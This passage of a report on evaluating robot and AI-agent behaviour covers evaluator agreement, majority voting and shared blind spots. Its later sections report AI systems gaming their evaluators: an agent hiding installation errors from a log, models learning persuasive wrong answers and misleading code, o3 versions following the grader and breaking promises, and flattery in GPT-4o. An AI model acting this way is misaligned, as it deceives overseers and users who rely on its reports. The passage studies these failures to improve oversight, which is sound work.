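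The grades come fairly close to people's overall impressions. Navasardyan and colleagues found that the grades matched, on average, 80% of the choices made by the two annotators who compared 200 pairs without seeing the grades. The annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. The grades also had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the order chosen by the reviewer who ranked attempts at three tasks. Most of that correlation comes from ranking successes above failures. Among successes alone, the correlation was 0.50, compared with 0.78 for a simple count of retries. Among failures, it was 0.34, compared with 0.45 for progress alone. For this reviewer, combining the answers with fixed weights predicted the order within each group less well than the best single question did.

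Annotators sometimes disagreed with the grades because they had overlooked brief retries or harmful events. But people may also notice such events and not care, which could explain why RoboArena's evaluators, who ran the trials themselves, often called two successful runs equivalent despite a retry or minor harm. In other cases the events did seem to matter. Where evaluators had preferred one of two successful runs with equal progress scores, deducting points for harm and retries raised agreement with their choices from 20% to 70%.

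The two explanations call for different remedies. If evaluators miss a toppled plate, a specific question about it should improve their answers. If they see it and don't mind, their answers to that question will still be accurate, but the designer should give those answers less weight. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by asking people for an overall choice, then whether anything had fallen over and whether that would change their mind.

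Raters can still miss the event when asked specific questions. Navasardyan and colleagues gave their questions to eleven vision-language models. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly labelled over 93% of the recordings without harm, but only 34.1% of those with severe harm.

A model also drafted the reference labels in that test, and people reviewed them for only 1,156 of the 2,301 recordings. In 756 of the reviewed recordings, the model's answers were uncertain, contradicted each other or conflicted with the original dataset. Reviewers changed the verdict on task completion in 26.8% of these cases and the severity of harm in 17.6%. The other 400 were a random sample of recordings without these problems, and reviewers changed at least one label in 10% of them. At that rate, about 115 of the unreviewed recordings, or 5% of the whole collection, contain a label that a reviewer would have changed.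 The actual number of errors could be higher, because a reviewer who sees a plausible draft may miss the same brief event that the model missed.

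## How far evaluators agree with one another and with themselves

RoboGrade's two annotators chose the same attempt in 88% of pairs. How good that is depends on how often two people would match by chance. Two people guessing between two attempts match half the time. In yes/no judgements where nearly every attempt fails, two people who almost always guess "fail" without watching will match almost always.

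### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two evaluators give the same answer. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured it on software agents. They took recordings of agents behaving badly, cut each one just before the mistake, and let another language model respond from there. Annotators scored the response from 0 to 5 against a rubric, with 4 or more counting as a pass. Eight annotators shared the work, with two for each response. On the 84 responses that both scored, their pass/fail verdicts matched 81.0% of the time.

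The annotators passed only 16.7% of responses, or one in six. Two people who each passed one response in six at random would both pass 1/36 of them and both fail 25/36, so they would agree 72.2% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the evaluators covered:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.810 − 0.722) / (1 − 0.722) ≈ 0.31

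A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The published figures imply that the two annotators both passed six responses, both failed 62 and split on 16. When one annotator passed a response, the other also passed it only 43% of the time, which matters more than the 81% overall agreement to a developer who wants good responses for a model to imitate.

Kappa depends heavily on how common each answer is. If half the responses had passed, the same 81% agreement would give a kappa of 0.62. An alternative, Gwet's AC1, sets chance agreement at 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "yes" answers. For these 84 responses, chance agreement is then 28% and AC1 is 0.74. Agreement on the same verdicts therefore looks poor or good depending on how chance is defined, so it helps to know the raw agreement and the share of each answer as well.

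Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of evaluators, with missing answers and with graded scales:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

On a rating scale, researchers can weight each disagreement by the square of the gap between the two ratings, so a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts 16 times as much as one between 4 and 5. When two evaluators give yes/no answers, alpha is usually close to kappa.

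### Agreement about what agents did

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compares the judgements of two annotators, one of them Im, on 120 customer-service conversations. The conversations come from a test called tau2-bench, in which an agent handles requests such as cancelling a flight under a written policy. Both annotators answered three yes/no questions about each conversation. They agreed least on whether the agent had followed the policy, although both had the policy in front of them. Im chose the conversations partly based on how automatic scoring methods had disagreed about them, so agreement on typical conversations may differ.

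In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) had six people compare pairs of customer-service conversations on one named quality: friendliness, clarity or whether the agent solved the problem. Each panel of three judged 75 pairs, and annotators could not declare a tie. The vote split two to one on 49% of pairs. Alpha was 0.45 in one panel and 0.24 in the other, where two of the annotators agreed on only 56% of pairs. Because the panels saw different pairs, the gap could come from either the annotators or the conversations.

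*RideWay* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that book taxi rides. One person and a panel of three language models gave the same success label to 90.7% of 75 trajectories (kappa 0.81). Two people judged which of two successful trajectories was more efficient. They agreed on all 17 pairs that differed in the number of messages to the user, but on only 78.3% of the 23 pairs that differed solely in tool calls, such as map searches. An extra search can be wasted effort or a sensible check. With so few pairs, the difference in agreement could be due to chance (exact test, p ≈ 0.06).

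In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) gave three computer-science students 156 situations in which an assistant was about to take an action, such as deleting a file. The students chose whether it should act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. Separately, two reviewers judged whether each of 200 tool calls carried out the intended action.

| Study and question | Items | People per item | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
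|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min: does the response pass? | 84 | 2 | 81.0% | κ 0.31 |
| Im: did the agent handle the request correctly? | 120 | 2 | 84.2% | κ 0.69 |
| Im: did it follow the policy? (first round) | 120 | 2 | 65.0% | κ 0.32 |
| Im: was it right to change the data, or not to? | 120 | 2 | 75.0% | κ 0.48 |
| Chang: which agent did better? | 150 pairs | 3 | 67.6% | α 0.35 |
| Han: which was more efficient? (only tool calls differ) | 23 pairs | 2 | 78.3% | κ 0.66 |
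| Pochampally: which of four responses? | 156 | 3 | 65.6% | α 0.44 |
| Pochampally: act or not? | 156 | 3 | 77.4% | α 0.54 |
| Pochampally: does the call do what was intended? | 200 | 2 | 97.0% | κ 0.69 |

Agreement is hard to compare across studies because the people, the material and the selection of items all differ. Within Im's study, though, the same two people judged the same conversations, and they agreed more about whether the agent had handled the request than about whether it had followed the rules. Pochampally's 97.0% agreement is high partly because nearly every call did what was intended, so chance alone would give about 90%.

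### Fewer answers to choose from

The two DelegationBench alphas for the 156 situations come from the same answers. Pochampally first compared all four options, then merged the three that stop short of acting. With four options, two annotators disagreed 34.4% of the time on average, while answers paired at random would disagree 61.1% of the time. After merging, the figures were 22.6% and 49.6%:

α (four answers) = 1 − 34.4 / 61.1 ≈ 0.44

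α (two answers) = 1 − 22.6 / 49.6 ≈ 0.54

Merging the answers raised agreement without making the students more reliable, since nobody answered again. It removed every disagreement about how the assistant should hold back, which was about a third of all disagreements. Merging can't lower raw agreement, but it can lower alpha because it also raises chance agreement. The increase in alpha therefore shows that these students agreed more on whether the assistant should act than on why it shouldn't. On the 59 situations where Pochampally could compare reasons, the 95% interval for alpha was 0.01 to 0.42.

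The coarser label is also less useful for training. An assistant that learns only "don't act yet" can't tell whether to ask "May I delete this?" or "Which file do you mean?". By the entropy formula given earlier, the mix of four answers could carry at most 1.54 bits per situation, and the merged answers at most 0.99. That loss doesn't matter to a developer who only needs to know when the assistant should stop. Students given only two options might also have divided the situations differently, but the study did not test this.

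### Agreement with oneself

An evaluator who answers the same question differently at different times can't agree consistently with anyone else. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) measured this self-consistency using German-to-English machine translations. Sixteen students rated 800 translations one at a time from 1 to 5, and 14 others compared the same translations in 400 pairs, with "no preference" as an option. A quarter of the items appeared twice, in different parts of the task.

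| Krippendorff's alpha | Five-point ratings | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Between people | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Same person, second time (average) | 0.40 | 0.51 |

People agreed with one another almost equally in the two formats. Individuals repeated their own judgements more consistently on pairs, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.16) and consistency varied widely from person to person. The study gives little support to the common belief that comparisons are more reliable than ratings, though the students found comparisons slightly easier.

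In both formats, people agreed with themselves more than with each other, so random slips can't account for all the disagreement between them. Similarly, the DelegationBench students gave the same answer to a situation and its paraphrase 83.3% of the time, while pairs of students agreed on 65.6% of all situations. This comparison is rough because only 16 situations had paraphrases.

### Correcting for strict and lenient evaluators

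Two people may rank attempts identically but use different parts of the scale, one giving 3s to 5s and the other 1s to 3s. A standard correction subtracts each person's average from their ratings and divides by their standard deviation, which measures how widely the ratings spread. Kreutzer and colleagues found that this raised agreement on the five-point scale from 0.23 to 0.28. Reward models trained on the corrected ratings also tracked translation quality better than Bradley-Terry models trained on pairwise comparisons.

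The correction assumes that all evaluators saw equally good attempts. If one evaluator watched a robot's first clumsy attempts and another watched it a week later, equalising their averages would erase the robot's progress from the ratings. The correction also removes the fixed standard, so a corrected rating no longer shows whether an attempt was good.

Dropping the least consistent raters had a larger effect. Keeping only the eight most self-consistent of the 16 raters raised agreement on corrected ratings to 0.51. For pairs, keeping the five most consistent of 14 raised agreement from 0.24 to 0.39. Kreutzer and colleagues chose these cut-offs after seeing how agreement changed, so agreement might improve less in a new group. The method also requires asking everyone some questions twice.

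### What a majority vote can fix

Suppose three evaluators each judge correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time.

The gain depends on one evaluator being right when another is wrong. If the same 20% of attempts fool all three evaluators, for instance because the camera never shows the plate, the majority is right only 80% of the time. In the middle column below, one attempt in ten fools everyone, and each evaluator judges the remaining attempts correctly with probability 8/9, so each evaluator is still right 80% of the time overall.

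| Evaluators | Unrelated mistakes | Half the mistakes shared | All mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% | 80% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% | 80% |
| Very many | 100% | 90% | 80% |

Agreement rates don't show which column applies. If three independent evaluators were each right 80% of the time, any two of them would agree on 68% of pairs, almost exactly what Chang and colleagues observed. But any two would also agree on 68% if all three gave the same answer to 35% of pairs and each tossed a coin for the rest. Even if those shared answers were all right, their majority vote would be right only 68% of the time, the same as a single evaluator.

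Majority voting can make detection worse when most evaluators miss something. If each evaluator has a 40% chance of noticing a toppled plate, a majority of three notices it only 35% of the time. Counting the plate as toppled if anyone reports it raises detection to 78%, but also causes more false alarms. If each evaluator wrongly reports a toppled plate 5% of the time, at least one of the three does so 14% of the time.

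Min and colleagues used three language models as judges and averaged their scores. The resulting verdicts matched people's 81.0% of the time, compared with 65.5% to 79.8% for the individual models. Averaging could not remove the models' shared leniency, as all three gave higher average scores (2.02 to 2.90) than people did (1.68). Disagreement between models is still a useful warning that their verdict may be wrong. In Han and colleagues' study, the model panel's verdict matched the human's 93.4% of the time when the panel was unanimous, but only 78.6% of the time on the 14 trajectories where it split.

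### Estimating who is accurate

A simple majority gives careful and careless evaluators the same weight. Statistical models can estimate each person's accuracy from the votes alone, an approach that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. Their algorithm estimates the right answers from the votes, compares each evaluator's votes with those estimates, gives the more accurate evaluators more weight, and repeats until the estimates settle.

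A simplified version shows why this is possible. If two evaluators are right with probabilities a and b and make unrelated mistakes, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

With three evaluators, there are three such equations and three unknowns. In Chang and colleagues' first panel, the three pairs of annotators agreed on 81.3%, 65.3% and 70.7% of items. Solving the equations gives accuracies of about 84%, 96% and 72%.

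The best weight for each vote is log(a / (1 − a)), where a is the annotator's accuracy. The three weights here are 1.7, 3.2 and 1.0, so the second annotator would outvote the other two on every pair. Estimates from 75 pairs are too uncertain to justify that. The method also assumes that a right answer exists and that annotators' mistakes are unrelated. If two annotators overlooked the same thing, they would raise each other's estimated accuracy, and someone who noticed it would look unreliable.

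### Confidence, clearer rules and written reasons

Asking people how sure they are helps identify difficult items. Chang and colleagues' annotators marked each choice as a guess, a leaning or certain. On the 41 pairs that all three annotators marked as certain, alpha was 0.55, compared with 0.27 on the other pairs. Even when two annotators were both certain about a pair, they chose differently 22% of the time.

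People also use confidence scales differently. On a scale from 1 to 5, the three DelegationBench annotators averaged 4.99, 4.49 and 3.30, and the first gave a 5 to every situation but one. Pochampally therefore did not combine their ratings. Confidence ratings can help decide which items need another opinion, but using them to weight judgements would mostly favour people who habitually rate their confidence highly.

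Clearer rules can improve some measures of agreement but not others. After the first round of policy judgements, Im and the second annotator met once to clarify the question, then judged all 120 conversations again. They decided to count an agent as compliant if the final state complied, even if the agent had corrected a misstep along the way. Raw agreement rose from 65.0% to 74.2%, and AC1 rose from 0.32 to 0.60. Kappa fell slightly, from 0.32 to 0.31, because both annotators now said "compliant" more often, which raised chance agreement from about 49% to 63%.

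The new rule also shifted their judgements from the agent's conduct towards the outcome, which is easier to agree on. The equivalent for the cup task would be to stop counting a dropped cup against the robot if it racks the cup in the end. Agreement would probably improve, but the robot could no longer learn from the labels not to drop things.

The two annotators still disagreed on at least one question in 62 of the 120 conversations. They settled these disagreements in a meeting and recorded a written reason for each decision. One problem was that the rules didn't cover a customer who confirmed a request but left before the agent carried it out. The annotators added a rule and applied it to seven conversations. Such meetings produce a complete set of labels and a record of the reasons for them, but two people can also persuade each other to accept a wrong label.

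Evaluators can also give reasons from the start. In *RobotArena ∞*, Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had online workers compare videos of simulated robots and explain each choice in their own words. They required explanations to keep workers attentive, and report that doing so made the judgements more accurate. Explanations can also show what someone was judging, which a vote alone doesn't, but they take time, and people can invent a justification after a hasty choice.

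### Carelessness and different values

All these methods treat disagreement at least partly as error. That is reasonable when the cause is carelessness, because an evaluator who looks away and misses the second grasp would want the answer corrected. But two evaluators who disagree over whether a fumble is worse than a toppled plate haven't made a mistake, and a third vote only shows which view is more common.

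Evaluators' mistakes and real differences in preference can produce the same split in votes. Suppose 60% of evaluators favour an attempt that toppled a plate over one that fumbled. If the first attempt really is better and each person judges correctly 60% of the time, a majority of 101 evaluators is right about 98% of the time. If 60% of people instead mind fumbling more than toppling, the majority will produce the same label just as often, but the label won't record that the other 40% have a different preference.

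In 12 pairs of situations in DelegationBench, Pochampally changed only whether the user had asked for the action or for something narrower. In one pair, for example, the user asked the assistant either to move a meeting or just to check the calendar for conflicts. The share of votes for acting fell from 80.6% to 52.8% when the user had asked for less, but the majority still favoured acting in eight of the 12 narrower versions. One student's rate of approval fell by 8 percentage points and another's by 58, which suggests that they had different ideas of how much freedom an assistant should have, a difference that the majority labels barely show.

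Developers can preserve differences between evaluators by storing each vote with a code for the person who gave it, then training on the share of votes or on each person's answers separately. Repeating questions helps to identify carelessness, because careless evaluators change their answers more often than people with settled values do. It can't distinguish someone who doesn't mind toppled plates from someone who never notices them, since both will give the same answer every time.

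## Errors that evaluators share

Comparing evaluators with one another can't reveal a mistake they all make. With an independent source of facts, such as a full set of software tests or an answer key, researchers can find such mistakes and measure whether training on the evaluators' answers makes these mistakes more common.

### A hand in front of the camera

In 2017, OpenAI used comparisons of video clips to train a simulated robot hand to grasp objects. Instead of gripping the object, the hand learned to move in front of it, which looked like a grasp from the camera's viewpoint.

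A single camera shows depth poorly, so a hand hovering in front of an object can cover the same part of the screen as a hand closed around it. Every evaluator would have seen the same view, so extra votes would probably only have made a wrong label look more reliable.

OpenAI instead changed what the evaluators saw by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. It says this dealt with the problem, but its post gives no error rates, so the size of the improvement is unknown. A second camera at the side should also make depth easier to judge, but evaluators would have two videos to watch, and the hand might still reach a position that looks right from both angles.

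In a simulator, a program could check the stored positions instead of the picture, for example by requiring that the fingers touch the object and that the object rises with the hand. Wan and colleagues describe such checks as repeatable and say they need few resources to run once the necessary measurements exist, but are reliable only if the written rule matches the task. A rule that checks only contact and height would accept a hand that crushes the object. Outside a simulator, a robot usually has to infer success from imperfect sensors, so the check can miss whatever the camera doesn't capture.

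### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a mathematical account of this problem. Their evaluator wants the right things and reasons sensibly, but sees only part of each attempt and has to guess the rest. The model uses four quantities:

- G(s) is the true total reward of trajectory s.
- O(s) is what the evaluator sees of it.
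- B(s′ | O(s)) is the probability, in the evaluator's mind, that the trajectory was really s′.
- G_obs(s) is the evaluator's estimate of the total reward.

The estimate is an average over everything that might have happened:

G_obs(s) = the sum over all s′ of B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

The evaluator then compares attempts according to the Bradley-Terry model, with G_obs as the score. An algorithm that assumes evaluators see everything will learn G_obs and treat it as G. Reinforcement learning then produces the policy whose attempts look best to the evaluator.

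In one of the researchers' examples, an agent tries to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a toolkit for running calculations on a graphics card. The evaluator reads only the log. The agent can install CUDA normally or with a command that keeps error messages out of the log. Suppose the CUDA installation works half the time, and the outcomes have the values in the table. A hidden failure is worth 1 point less than a visible one because nobody knows that anything needs fixing.

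| Outcome | True value | Evaluator's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Both installations work | 11 | 11 |
| The second fails and the log shows the error | −4 | −4 |
| The second fails and the error is hidden | −5 | −2 |
| The agent stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 |

The last two outcomes leave identical logs, which mention only the drivers. If the evaluator considers them equally likely, the estimate for both is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−5) = −2. The two ways of attempting the second installation then compare as follows:

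- Showing errors is worth ½ × 11 + ½ × (−4) = 3.5, and looks worth 3.5.
- Hiding errors is worth ½ × 11 + ½ × (−5) = 3, but looks worth ½ × 11 + ½ × (−2) = 4.5.

Training therefore teaches the agent to hide its errors, because the evaluator prefers a log that might come from a run without a failure to one that shows a failure. The evaluator does not prefer hidden failures in themselves. With these values, training stops favouring hidden errors only if the evaluator is more than 5/6 sure that a failure occurred when the log shows no errors.

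Strong suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose the second installation works only one time in ten, so the best policy is to stop after the drivers, and the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. Stopping is worth 1, but the evaluator values it at −4.4 because it leaves a silent log. Attempting the installation with errors showing is worth −2.5, and the evaluator values it correctly. The agent therefore learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail.

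Lang and colleagues describe two problems with learned policies. In deceptive inflation, the learned policy looks better than the truly best policy, and evaluators overestimate it more. In overjustification, the learned policy performs worse than the truly best policy, but evaluators underestimate it less. The paper proves that the learned policy shows at least one of these problems if each state always produces the same observation, the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best.

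An agent can also overjustify by making its effort conspicuous. In another example, the log records nothing when an installation succeeds, unless the agent chooses a detailed log, which the evaluator would rather not read. When the simulated evaluator believed there was a 90% chance that a missing entry meant success, the agent skipped the installation. When the evaluator believed the chance was 10%, the agent did the installation and produced the detailed log. A robot arm might similarly learn to hold the cup up to the camera for a few seconds before racking it, which would prove that it had a grip but waste time.

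In the model, the evaluator's suspicion never changes. If the agent always attempted the second installation and hid its errors, every silent log would mean a failed installation. An evaluator who knew this would estimate such a log at −5, and hiding errors would no longer benefit the agent. Lang and colleagues show that an evaluator who knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would not be misled on average. They consider this unrealistic, and it's especially hard during training because the policy keeps changing.

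To fix this, they propose giving the algorithm a model of what evaluators can see and what evaluators assume about the rest. They tested this with computed answers from a simulated evaluator in four versions of the installation examples. Standard training produced the wrong policy in all four, while training that accounted for the limited view produced the right one in three.

The remedy failed in the remaining case because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Comparisons therefore determine only an average of the two outcomes' values, and the algorithm can wrongly assign a high value to success with suppressed errors. One of the three successful cases had the same ambiguity, and the researchers attributed its correct result to luck. The method also requires a description of the evaluator's beliefs, which a real project would have to estimate.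 If the evaluator's answers leave no ambiguity, small errors in that description cause only small errors in the learned values. If ambiguity remains, evaluators need to see more of at least some attempts.

### What people overlook in robot videos

Evaluators may miss important details even when a video shows them. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) first watched 12 people compare 36 pairs of videos in which a simulated arm moved a can from a table to a bin. The participants then reviewed recordings of their own sessions. One had missed a minor collision between the can and the table. Several said they had struggled to decide what to judge because they didn't yet know how widely the attempts varied.

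The researchers then built an interface to help with this and tested it on 42 other people. Half used an ordinary screen with two videos side by side. The other half used FARPLS, which adds several kinds of help:

- Buttons replay key moments, such as collisions, the pick-up and the can's highest point.
- Charts show where an attempt is unusual, for example in the length of its path.
- The first pairs cover a wide range of behaviour, so that people can settle on their criteria early.
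- After every ten or so pairs, the program repeats an earlier one. It praises a consistent answer and suggests a rest after an inconsistent one.

Afterwards, the researchers asked the 21 people with the ordinary screen which features they had noticed. The table shows how many people missed each one.

| Feature | People who neglected it |
|---|---|
| Power use | 18 |
| Contact force | 14 |
| Orientation of the gripper and can | 8 |
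| Speed, smoothness of speed, grasp position | 7 each |
| Path length, time taken | 6 each |
| Distance from edges and height, smoothness of path | 2 each |
| Collisions | 0 |

The video doesn't show power use or force, so evaluators couldn't have noticed them by watching more carefully. The other features were at least partly visible. The zero for collisions means that everyone paid attention to collisions in general, but some people may still have missed individual ones. This fits the evidence that people comparing whole videos sometimes miss brief retries and harm, even when they care about them.

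People using FARPLS repeated their earlier answers 89% of the time, compared with 79% for people using the ordinary screen, a statistically significant difference. They also felt better supported in finding relevant features and comparing the videos. But they took 39% longer, about 31 minutes instead of 23. They were no less worried about overlooking details, and the two groups were about equally confident in their answers.

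The evidence of fatigue comes mainly from what participants said. Three of the 12 people in the first study described boredom or exhaustion, and one called the task "incredibly tedious". In the second study, FARPLS users found the work less boring than the other group did. Both groups got faster as they went along, which could be due to practice, haste or both. Lyu and colleagues don't report whether consistency fell towards the end of a session, so we can't tell from their results how many pairs a person can judge before fatigue affects the answers.

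Better consistency also doesn't prove better accuracy. If the interface highlights a collision every time a pair appears, people will probably base both answers on it. That would help if the collision mattered, but it could also distract them from something more serious. The interface helps everyone with the same 11 features, so they might all overlook another one that matters. The study design also can't separate the effect of the highlights from that of the ordering and the messages about consistency. The researchers did not train a reward model on the answers, so the study doesn't show whether the extra time produced a better robot.

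### Simulated evaluators with known faults

To find out which mistakes matter for training, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, replaced people with programs that judged clips by a known true reward. Each program had one deliberate fault. The chance that it preferred clip A to clip B was

P(A beats B) = σ(β × (A's total − B's total))

where β sets how carefully the program judges. As β grows without limit, the program always picks the clip with the higher total, and when β is 0 it tosses a coin. The researchers tested five faults:

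| Fault | What the simulated evaluator does |
|---|---|
| Random slips | Reverses one answer in ten |
| Noisy judgement | Uses β = 1, so it errs most often on close pairs |
| Short memory | Gives each step 10% less weight than the one after it |
| Ties | Answers "equally good" when the totals are close |
| Skipping | Gives no answer when neither clip is any good |

With short memory, a fall ten steps before the end of a clip counts about a third as much as one at the end.

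Two algorithms learned from these programs on four simulated tasks, two with walking robots and two with a robot arm. Random slips and noisy judgement, which produced wrong answers, often led to poor policies. Softening the labels, a standard way to make a network less sensitive to wrong ones, did not solve this problem. Ties and skipped questions did little damage, and on the hardest walking task they gave better results than an evaluator that always named the better clip. Developers may therefore get better results by letting people say "I can't tell" than by forcing a choice.

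Collecting more answers should reduce the effect of random slips, but not of a blind spot that all evaluators share. The five simulated evaluators have no such blind spot because they read the true reward directly. A hand in front of the camera could not fool them, and an agent has nothing to gain by hiding a failure. They also don't get tired or change their standards as the robot improves. The researchers tested one fault at a time to isolate its effect and acknowledge that a single fault may not describe a real person. Combining faults would make the simulated evaluators more realistic, but studying shared errors would also require restricting what they can see, as in the experiments by Lang and colleagues.

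### Persuasive wrong answers

An evaluator can have all the necessary evidence but too little time to use it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether models trained on human approval learn to exploit this. They used two small language models from 2023 with about 7 billion parameters each. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. Both tasks had known right answers. Three to five people with no time limit had settled the answers to the passage questions, and the programming problems had an average of 34 tests each.

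The researchers trained the question-answering model twice, using a different reward model each time. One reward model had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about such passages. The other had learned from general comparisons of chatbot answers by users of Chatbot Arena, a public website. The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The reward correlated with people's verdicts (0.59) almost as closely as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

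Evaluators then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question answering had three minutes for each passage, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes for each program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The table shows the results in per cent and the change in approval in percentage points.

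| Training reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved, before → after | Verdicts that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on arguments | +6.0 | 41.0 → 65.1 | 42.9 → 58.5 |
| Chatbot comparisons | +9.4 | 46.7 → 70.2 | 40.8 → 48.2 |
| Two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6 → 47.9 | 31.3 → 45.7 |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs. The middle column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so an easier or harder mix of questions can't explain the rise. In the first run, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

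Depending on the run, 71% to 90% of the evaluators made more mistakes judging the model after its training than before. The people it misled were not the ones whose judgements had shaped the Chatbot Arena reward. The model had learned something that misled evaluators in general, so hiring a new group to check the result would not have solved the problem.

The evaluators' comments suggest how this happened. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes argued for one option and ended up defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. The programming model's code became harder to read, so evaluators relied on running tests. Wrong programs often passed all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, whereas before training they typically failed the first. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after training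 and wrote slightly more tests for them, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the result.

A control experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests that the reward was the cause. When they rewarded correctness itself, the model became more accurate, and its remaining mistakes misled people far less often. For programs, running the full set of tests is therefore a better remedy than asking more people to read the code. It also has the strongest evidence of the remedies here, but it works only where such tests exist.

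More time should help evaluators find the right answer, as the untimed answer key suggests, but the experiment did not vary the time limit. More time may also not be enough, because the first reward model learned from people who judged arguments without time limits, and training on that reward still produced more persuasive mistakes. A reward model only approximates the people it learned from, and training can exploit the difference.

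Two other remedies have less support. Wen and colleagues tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own model. They also discuss AI assistants that break up a task, write tests, criticise an answer or debate it, but note that researchers had mostly not tried these on subtle, misleading errors. An assistant can also miss what the evaluator misses, as the vision-language models did with severe harm in RoboGrade's recordings.

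The exact percentages are specific to small models of that period, two tasks and short time limits. Current models make fewer mistakes on such tasks, so they have fewer to conceal, but they may also defend the remaining ones more convincingly. The experiment can't show which effect is larger.

### Siding with the grader

The models in that experiment could have become persuasive without representing the evaluator, because training reinforced whatever earned approval. A more capable model may learn to work out what its judge rewards and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The judge in that study was an automated grader, not a person.

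When a grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the developers. To tell them apart, the researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one way of writing code and the company's leadership preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then writes code the way the grader in its own documents rewards, the model is following the grader rather than the leadership.

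The documents had to cover the preferences of both the grader and the users. In early trials, documents about only one party's preference led models to assume that others shared it, so a model that followed the grader might have been trying to please the users. Simply stating the grader's preference in the prompt was also unreliable, because a capable model may recognise a test and give the answer it expects the tester to want.

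The researchers applied this method to four stages of the o3 run, using harmless choices such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions followed the grader's preference more often. Their choices in conflicts between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed much less. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

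They then tested a choice that mattered. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents said that the company's leadership wanted the opposite. A similar gap appeared on a second task, in which the model could falsify a report.

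An evaluator who saw the late version keep its promise in the right-hand condition would have rightly approved, but that approval would not have shown how the model would behave under a different grader. More evaluators, more time and better cameras can't help, because the behaviour contains no error to find. Højmark and colleagues argue that adding more training situations may not help either, since a model that predicts its grader well gets top scores in those too. They offer a way to detect the tendency during training, but not to remove it.

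The result depends on the invented documents having changed little besides what the model expects of its grader. The researchers checked this on three models they had trained to please a known party. The method identified the models that favoured the grader and the leadership on all four sets of tasks, but it clearly identified the model that favoured users on only one set. The researchers attribute the weaker result to weak training of that model. The experiment did not test whether models treat human evaluators in the same way as automated ones.

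### Approval from users

A problem with approval reached the public on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

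OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a later account, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI says that the update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but that the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal.

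*OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update* quotes OpenAI as saying that the buttons, together with its efforts to make better use of memory and fresher data, could have contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI offered this explanation after the event and without a controlled comparison, so it can't show how much of the sycophancy came from the buttons.

A thumbs-up is a yes/no judgement without a stated question, so it can mean that the answer was correct or that the user enjoyed being agreed with. Someone who asks whether to quit their job on impulse may well approve of an encouraging reply, and a million such users would make the same mistake for the same reason. They also rate the advice before they can see its consequences.

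*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers found the model slightly "off", but that positive results from user trials persuaded OpenAI to release it. Those trials had the same weakness as the buttons, because both measured people's immediate reactions. The testers' instructions focused on tone and style and did not explicitly mention sycophancy. Asking them a specific question, such as "Did the model agree with something it should have challenged?", might have produced evidence to support their unease.

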